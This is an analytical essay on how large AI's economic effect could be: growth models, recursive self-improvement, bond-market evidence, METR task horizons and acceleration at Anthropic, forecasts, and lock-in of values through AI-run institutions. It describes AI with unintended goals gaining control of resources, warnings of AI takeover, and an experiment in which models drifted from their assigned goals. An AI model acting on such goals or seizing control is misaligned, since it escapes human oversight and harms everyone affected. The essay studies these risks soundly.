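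The same formulas give the share of tasks that would have to be automated for output to rise sevenfold, as it would in a century of ordinary growth. At σ = 0.5, that share is 86 percent if output from the other tasks stays fixed and 63 percent if displaced workers move into them. At σ = 0.2, the shares are 99.96 percent and about 80 percent. So whether people can change jobs matters about as much as how hard it is to substitute one task for another, and a sevenfold rise doesn't necessarily require AI that can do everything.

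Jones and Tonetti apply their formula to actual shares of the economy. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5. If cognitive work is a third of the economy and σ is 0.3, their preferred value, AI that could do an unlimited amount of that work would raise output by only about 19 percent. This calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed. If the freed office workers doubled the labour available for manual tasks, the same assumptions would give a rise of about 48 percent. That is still far below sevenfold, partly because the number of machines is assumed not to change.

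Assuming that AI's input is unlimited also overstates its possible effect. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added at most nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise no more than tenfold, even if every task were automated. They estimated in 2023 that all the computers in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. More and better chips would raise that limit, but they have to be built first.

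### One-off gains and lasting acceleration

All these results are one-off rises in output, which economists call level effects. A tenfold rise means growth of 26 percent a year if it is spread over ten years, 4.7 percent over fifty years, and 2.3 percent over a century. The same automation could therefore produce a century of growth in a decade or have an effect much like the arrival of electricity, depending on how quickly people adopt it.

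After a one-off rise, growth can end up slower than before. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which 5 percent of tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, always need a person. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at these tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5 percent a year, a quarter of today's growth rate.

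For growth to keep accelerating, the gains must feed back into the process that produces them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition for AI research. It depends on the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when the efficiency of AI algorithms rises by 1 percent, while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. The threshold is 1, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor. Above it progress accelerates, and below it the efficiency of the algorithms grows ever more slowly.

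The answer has two parts. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. The condition is

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1,

where *a* is the direct effect, *b* is the effect of algorithms on AI's capabilities, and *c* is the effect of those capabilities on research. Take made-up values of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, which give a total of 1.12. When *A* doubles, improvements arrive about 2.17 times as fast, so the growth rate of *A* rises by about 9 percent. Now suppose that AI researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, which reduces *c* to 0.5. The total falls to 0.85, and each doubling of *A* lowers the growth rate by about 10 percent.

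Cunningham and colleagues argue that even full automation of AI research might not set off an intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding good ideas rises fast enough. I. J. Good had thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A rough calculation using 2026 data put the feedback below the threshold for an explosion, but rising.

The feedback condition also helps in judging Karnofsky's reply to his own objection. He argues that extreme automation would not have to cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. More robots would supply more energy and materials, which would be used to build more computers and robots. AI with goals its makers never intended could then gain control of dangerous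 amounts of both, even if people still taught in every school and judged every court case.

This avoids the bottlenecks in schools and courts, but bottlenecks inside the loop would still limit its output. If robots can do everything in a mine except repair each other, the number of human mechanics limits how much the mine produces. Karnofsky admits he has not shown that such a loop could run without bottlenecks, and hopes someone will examine it in detail.

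Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* divides the narrow loop into three: AI improving its own software, designing better chips, and producing more chips. Forethought puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50, 65 and 80 percent, respectively. The software loop is the least likely to do so but could run the fastest, because better software doesn't have to be made in a factory.

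AI that rapidly improves its own software might still have little effect on the rest of the world. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from the broad abilities that most other work requires. The narrow abilities could improve quickly while the economy grew at its usual rate. Automating physical production may matter more for growth, and automating research without it might not be enough. In a review of the economic models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, because machines could then make more machines.

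### Why growth economists disagree

Economists on both sides of the argument use models in which AI can, in principle, cause explosive growth. They disagree mainly about how much work AI will take over and how soon.

Erdil and Besiroglu base their main argument on the old loop between people, ideas and resources that Karnofsky describes, which AI able to replace workers would close again. In their model, output is *A* × *K*^β, where *A* is technology and *K* is everything that money can build, including AI workers. Growth becomes explosive if

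*r* + β > 1,

where *r* is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. US data suggest that *r* is about 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68. If a second copy of every factory, machine and AI worker would double output, β is 1, and the economy passes the test easily. The argument thus allows for new ideas becoming much harder to find. It doesn't allow for important work that only people can do.

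Their second argument requires only cheap AI workers and no new technology. Using 2023 hardware prices and a mid-range estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, they estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that saved 20 percent of its output could then build AI workers and machines fast enough to grow by more than 30 percent a year. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, each AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would soon offset the higher cost, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

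Tom Davidson reached a similar view in 2021. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he gave explosive growth this century a 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled research in several sectors at once, so that progress in one helps the others and higher output funds more research in all of them. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of tasks in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI keeps taking over tasks quickly enough. That condition matters because the main argument against explosive growth is that automation is slow.

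Charles Jones, the best-known advocate of that view, calls the hard-to-automate tasks weak links. His main evidence is historical. Growth has stayed at about 2 percent even though a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if the machines they already had kept improving as they did. Further improvements to machines that already do a task soon bring little benefit, so growth depends on giving machines new tasks.

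The 87 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks were automated in which year, a method they call heroic, and a lower value of σ reduces the figure to 57 percent. The history also involves machines that could take over only some kinds of work, so it is less informative about AI that could take over nearly all of them.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the effects of automating both production and research. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have across American business since 1950, by 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. Whether machines will eventually do every task makes no visible difference for 75 years. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have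 in the computer industry, by 9.5 points a year. Growth then approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. AI's effect is close to ordinary for most of this century in the first version, but passes the level of the Industrial Revolution within about fifteen years in the second.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Another source of disagreement is timing. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

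Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses a different method and reaches a much lower estimate. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. If AI made 5 percent of the economy's work 15 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.75 percent. Using existing estimates of both quantities, Acemoglu finds a rise of at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He thinks even that may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks with clear measures of success, which are easier for AI than tasks like diagnosing a persistent cough, an example given by MIT Sloan.

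This method suits a technology that makes existing work somewhat cheaper. It leaves out AI's effect on research, and the estimates it relies on predate AI that can carry out long projects by itself. So its result doesn't conflict with Erdil and Besiroglu's, which is about AI that can replace workers in most or all tasks. Someone could accept both if they expected the first kind of AI this decade and the second kind later.

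Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward, because the economy can't grow much faster until AI has strengthened nearly every link, whereas an attacker only has to break one. AI that was superhuman at software engineering but only ordinary at everything else might barely affect national income, but someone could use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such a catastrophe could make these decades decisive even if growth never rose above 2 percent.

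## How large AI's effect is likely to be

Businesses are investing heavily in AI, though most of their investments would pay off without a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so total growth would speed up even if neither company's did.

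Spending plans are better evidence of expectations, since companies pay for data centres before they know what the data centres will earn. Wachter and Wachter inferred growth expectations from the capital spending of the big American technology firms and from industry forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that Wachter and Wachter concluded the spending implies an expectation of high GDP growth, with a large margin of uncertainty.

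Share prices are harder to interpret because they rise when investors expect higher profits, and a company can profit enormously from a technology that leaves economic growth at 2 percent a year. Economists have therefore looked at government bonds, whose promised payments don't depend on how AI companies perform.

### The interest-rate test

In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a way to infer expectations about AI from real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They developed it later that year in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

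Suppose people expect AI to make them much richer in twenty years. An extra thousand dollars will then matter less to them than it does today, so they save less and borrow more. Lenders can charge more, and the real interest rate rises. Now suppose people expect AI to kill everyone. Money saved for twenty years' time would probably be useless, so again they save less, and again the rate rises. A standard approximation puts both effects into one formula:

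*r* ≈ ρ + γ*g* + *x*

Here ρ is impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and *x* is the yearly chance of extinction. If γ is 2, raising expected growth from 2 to 10 percent adds 16 percentage points to the interest rate. A 3 percent yearly chance of extinction adds about 3 points. Uncertainty lowers the rate, because people who don't know how rich they will be save more as a precaution.

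Chow and his co-authors observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly underestimating it.

How much low interest rates count against transformative AI depends on the probability in question. Suppose a thirty-year bond would yield 2 percent after inflation in a world without transformative AI. If investors see a 20 percent chance that AI will make the final payment worthless to them before it arrives, through either extinction or extreme abundance, they will pay 20 percent less for the bond, which raises its yield to only about 2.8 percent. A 50 percent chance would raise it to 4.4 percent. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a transformation within thirty years, but weak evidence against a one-in-five chance, because many other things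 move long-term rates by 0.8 points.

Interest rates might also respond more strongly than the simple formula implies. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households try to build up wealth before the technology arrives, and one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent otherwise. But rates might instead respond less, because economic growth "is not really one thing", as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues. If growth only means more of the same goods, an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it brings entirely new goods, such as a drug that adds thirty healthy years, an extra dollar might be worth more in the future than now, giving people a reason to save.

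Andrews and Farboodi tracked yields on US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple theory predicts the opposite, that yields should rise on good news about AI. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. No set of three or fewer releases accounts for the pattern.

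In the simple theory, the average fall in yields means that investors lowered either their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Both would be odd reactions to faster progress in AI. But investors could expect faster growth and still push yields down if they thought the gains would go mostly to wealthy shareholders, who save much of what they earn. Kung and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that growth from AI could also lower yields by improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer. A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), complicates all of these explanations because it found that yields fell around releases of models that stay on the company's own servers but rose around releases of models that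 anyone can download.

Bond investors seem to think that AI matters for the whole economy, but their trades don't show how much or in which direction. Even a large rise in interest rates wouldn't show whether investors expected fast growth or extinction, since either expectation would raise rates.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the professionals took. The model's *time horizon* is the professionals' time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

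A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success applies across tasks of that length, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

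The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). If that rate continued, the horizon would pass a working month in under ten months and a working year in under two years.

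The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

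Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how human time translates into difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early progress was easy, but current models' time horizons are already well past 30 minutes.

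These figures are hard to keep up with, as one forecast shows. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, though it was measured on different tasks.

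In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks in its own research that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Despite this fast progress, AI that can do a 27-hour test task half the time may fail at half of the much shorter tasks that come up in a real laboratory.

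METR gives some reasons for the difference. Its test tasks come with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, and the people who set the human times were new to the tasks. An engineer who has spent three years on a company's software knows a great deal that isn't written in any instructions. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that it scores substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic check is used.

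### Faster research at Anthropic

AI's ability to complete longer tasks would matter most if it let AI accelerate AI research. In November 2026 METR concluded that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the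 cause. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

The figure of 1.9 depends on choices in the analysis, and other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it found a speed-up of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

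Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace implies for the people doing the research:

1. An AI model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that power. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
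2. Better algorithms take both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more work still. Cotra arrives at a speed-up of about ten times for each researcher.

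Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold speed-up, which fits the calculation, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra adds that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The same calculation also gives a reason for caution. On Cotra's assumptions, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress, because they have to wait for experiments. That is a large bottleneck in the industry where AI has the most direct effect, and extrapolating to superintelligence assumes that AI's help will grow fast enough to overcome it. METR saw no sign that such limits would soon stop the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts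 of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

### Work that is hard to check

Most of the measured progress is in work where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for acceleration on several measures of AI capability and found it on three, which mostly test programming and mathematics. Companies can train AI on such problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each correct answer. Rewarding a good choice of research topic is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

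METR's November tests included some work of this second kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who studies the limits of AI, said he wasn't surprised.

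AI has gone far in mathematics, where work can be checked, but it may still lack some of the abilities mathematicians need. By July 2026 it had disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In an interview that month with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord called the result impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. But he said that mathematicians also have to decide which of the infinitely many true statements are interesting. Before Claude Shannon invented information theory, for example, nobody could have asked how much information a noisy channel can carry. Ord thought it unclear whether AI could ask such questions or create such theories. AI has since proved considerably more famous conjectures, but this doesn't settle the matter, because people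 had already chosen those questions.

Whether AI's judgment about philosophy matters for the size of its effect depends on what progress in AI requires. Ord distinguishes two ways of making progress. One is to try many small changes to existing methods and keep the ones that work, which AI may already be able to do. The other is to have rare creative ideas on the scale of neural networks. If the first is enough, progress could become explosive even if AI never shows good judgment about philosophy.

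Even superintelligence might take a long time to change the economy. Ord compares it to a brilliant graduate who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but whom nobody would put in charge of Apple. Some expertise comes from events that haven't happened yet, and running a million copies of an AI doesn't make those events happen sooner. He estimates that such an AI could take from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Pooling the experience of many copies could shorten that time.

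The economist Eli Dourado puts more weight on law and politics. He argues that growth is slow in housing, energy, transport and health mainly because of regulation, lawsuits and public opposition, according to an early 2023 summary in Future Matters, a newsletter on longtermism. Better AI doesn't remove these obstacles. Even if an AI could design a perfect apartment building in a second, the building would still need planning approval. But the rules differ between countries, and a government might relax its own if it saw a rival's economy growing at 10 percent a year.

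### Forecasts of different events

Forecasters who seem to disagree about AI timelines are often predicting different events. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the physical world. To compare forecasts, Cotra suggests estimating how many years of progress at the old pace fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one year once AI could do all their intellectual work.

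METR's findings on Anthropic led several forecasters to shorten their AI timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects it by 2030. Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the growth model in which AI workers make more AI workers, has longer timelines.

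| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
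| Ord | July 2026 | AI could take over the world if it wanted to, and science and technology advance at least twice as fast as before | Even odds by 2038 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group | Early 2023 | AGI | 10 percent by 2026, 50 percent by 2041 |

Only Ord's event includes a change in the pace of technology, and that change is a doubling, far short of a century of progress in a decade. An AI that beat every expert in late 2027 would fulfil the AI Futures Project's forecast even if it took another ten years to affect national income. Erdil's forecast covers the work AI can take over, not the effect of full automation on growth. In an earlier debate, he expected American growth to exceed 5 percent a year in 30 to 35 years, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected this in 10 to 15.

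The November forecasts also shouldn't be counted as independent, because the AI Futures Project and Christiano were both reacting to METR's study, most of whose evidence they couldn't see. But over several years, forecasters have mostly moved their dates earlier. Samotsvety's 2023 forecast gave an earlier date than its previous one, and Erdil has shortened his timelines more than once. If forecasters keep moving their dates earlier, they have probably been reacting too little to each piece of news.

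Ord thinks people often go wrong by treating a single date as settled. He could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, but thought it more likely to come after the current American presidency, perhaps after several more. Some plans make sense on only one timeline. A European alternative to American AI would be pointless if the decisive moment were two years away, but might be the most important project of all if it were ten years away. Ord also warns against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick the most convenient date. He thinks governments should prepare for an early arrival while building treaties and institutions that take many years, and that individuals should specialise so that together they cover the range of possible dates.

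### A defensible range of probabilities

To judge the size of AI's effect from these forecasts, a reader has to estimate the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all intellectual work by 2045, and the chance that, if it can, technology will then at some point before 2050 advance at least ten times as fast as it does now.

Someone who shares Erdil's timeline and expects slow experiments, laws and physical work to limit progress might answer 60 and 25 percent, which multiply to a 15 percent chance of a century of progress in a decade. Someone who gives equal weight to Ord and the AI Futures Project, and can't decide between the economists, might answer 80 and 50 percent, which gives a 40 percent chance. Someone who expects the acceleration at Anthropic to continue and spread might answer 95 and 75 percent, which gives about a 70 percent chance. The table divides the remaining probability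 on the assumption that AI will usually have an ordinary effect if it falls short of doing nearly all intellectual work, and will usually raise growth by at least as much as industrialization did if it reaches that level.

| Largest effect by 2050 | Slow spread | Middle view | Fast feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 30% | 10% |
| Comparable to the Industrial Revolution | 30% | 30% | 20% |
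| A century in a decade | 12% | 25% | 35% |
| Faster still | 3% | 15% | 35% |

These numbers are judgments, and the second probability is especially uncertain because nobody has seen an economy with AI of this kind. Still, probabilities near either extreme are hard to defend. Someone who puts the chance of an ordinary effect above 95 percent has to be nearly sure that AI will stall or that almost nothing will come of it if it keeps advancing. Putting the chance below 5 percent requires being nearly sure both that the technology will keep advancing and that it will be widely adopted, and there is much less evidence about adoption.

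The table also assumes that nobody deliberately stops the technology. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, which would end only if society found a compelling case for lifting it. If governments agreed on one and kept to it for decades, AI's effect by 2050 could be ordinary even if the fast forecasts were right about what was possible.

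## How decisions made during an AI transition could last

Even if AI produced a century of progress in a decade, the coming decades would be decisive only if the results lasted and could have been different. Suppose AI transforms society by 2040, and later wars, inventions and religions transform it again. What people did in 2035 might then have as little effect on the year 10,000 as a good Bronze Age harvest has on the present.

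MacAskill's term for an effect that would make a period decisive is persistent path-dependence. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he says that an effect qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- It could easily have failed to happen if history had gone differently.
- It will, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation.
- It changes how good one should expect civilisation to be, even in the very distant future.

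A rule about which side of the road to drive on might meet the first two conditions, but it would fail the third.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Human extinction fits their definition, but they worry most about the lock-in of values, after which no powerful group is likely to adopt values from outside a narrow set.

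Lock-in in this sense can happen while society keeps changing. If the United States rather than China became the dominant power after superintelligence, the long run could be very different even if the US government changed many times. Lock-in can also happen while people are still able to change course. A ruler who can rewrite the constitution at any time but never wants to may keep it in place for as long as a ruler who can't. MacAskill therefore treats lock-in as a large amount of path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

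Ordinary technological lock-in is too weak to make a choice last for millions of years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) attributes this kind of lock-in to sunk costs, organisational routines and the difficulty of getting everyone to switch at once. A country may keep an awkward railway gauge for a century because replacing every track and train would cost too much, but it can still switch once the benefits are large enough.

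### Why societies keep changing

History seems to count against the idea that anything could last so long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of this instability:

- *Foreign powers.* Japan's rulers had almost completely suppressed guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.
- *Ageing and death.* Successors often have different views from the leaders they replace.
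- *New technology.* Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.
- *Rebellion.* Many coups succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside.

Advanced AI might remove four sources of political and social change. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI officials would not grow old. New technology would eventually stop disrupting society because there would be little left to invent. Machines designed to obey the government could replace soldiers who might rebel. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot.

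Removing just one cause of political change might do little to make a regime last. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, rivals and rebels would soon overthrow most rulers who didn't age.

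### How an AI institution could keep its goal

*AGI and Lock-in* covers what would be feasible and mostly sets aside how likely it is. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, but it does not assume superintelligence. It considers a world government that has such AI and wants to enforce a particular constitution forever.

The government first has to store the constitution's meaning. Writing does this badly; for example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. An AI could discuss thousands of hard cases with the people who drafted the constitution, and the government could save that AI as a file and consult it later.

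Files decay as hardware fails, but digital error correction can make the damage negligible. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each digit, compare them regularly and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong between checks. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

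or 0.03 percent. With five copies it is about 0.001 percent, and with eleven it is less than one in two billion. Eleven copies and a check every year would leave less than a 0.05 percent chance of losing the digit in a million years. A whole AI has a vast number of digits and would need more copies or a more efficient code, but the extra cost is manageable because the error rate falls exponentially with the number of copies. The copies also have to be in different places, since one fire could destroy everything in a building.

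The government then needs officials who will pursue the stored goal. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but AI officials might not if engineers could reliably give them the intended goal. Researchers call this the alignment problem and have not solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant government would face a relatively easy version, because it would not need superhuman AI and could use slow, expensive checks while banning competing systems. If nobody solves even this version, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, and that outcome would also last.

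A working AI can change even if its original is stored perfectly. An AI official that serves for ten thousand years has to learn new facts and skills, and its values may shift as it learns. So the government would check its officials against the stored originals. It could start up an unchanged copy, describe a case to it and ask for a ruling, or describe the case in different ways to a hundred copies and follow the majority. MacAskill likens this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Officials with routine jobs could return to a tested state every day, and recently restored copies could supervise officials whose jobs required long experience.

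However, a copy made in 2050 would know nothing about the world of 5050. Somebody would have to teach it, and the lessons might change its mind. If the copies kept disagreeing about some subject, a very cautious government could forbid its AI to think about that subject or, in the extreme case, halt philosophical and technological progress altogether. Stagnation makes stability easier, which is why Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable if it stayed on Earth for millions of years. But they allow that if careful moral reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions, only institutions that refuse to reflect could preserve other values.

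Natural disasters would be a small threat. Toby Ord has estimated the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give humanity a 37 percent chance of surviving them for a million years. An AI civilisation would do better, because it would not need crops and could store enough energy to last through years of darkness after an asteroid impact. In about a billion years the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, so the institution would have to be able to operate elsewhere by then.

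Human rivals would be a bigger threat, but the government could watch them. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together could probably do at least as much computation as a human brain. Having an AI guard one person around the clock would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the cost would fall to between $300 and $15,000 a year after ten years. The government might not need to watch everybody so closely, because it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space.

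Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but they are less sure that AI would keep its goals. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

### Whether AI will keep its goals

Experiments on current AI can test a small part of this. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told AI models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, but exposed them to messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while seven models from 2025 showed almost no drift.

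The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Some drifted further, and others seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In another test, the researchers changed the instructions partway through from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Two of the models consistently failed to switch.

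A permanent institution would face both problems, because its officials would inherit the records and habits of earlier officials and would also have to accept legitimate changes. Resetting officials to stored originals is a way to avoid inherited drift, but Menon's experiments didn't test it. Forty rounds of trading are also very weak evidence about how an institution would govern for a million years.

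Replacing an old AI system with a better one would be harder than preserving the old one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers AI that helps to build a successor only if the successor will keep the same guarantees and require them of the next system. The paper predicts that this would be extremely difficult, because people can't yet reliably steer even one generation of AI. A dominant government could avoid the problem by never upgrading, but a government with competitors might lose to them unless it upgraded.

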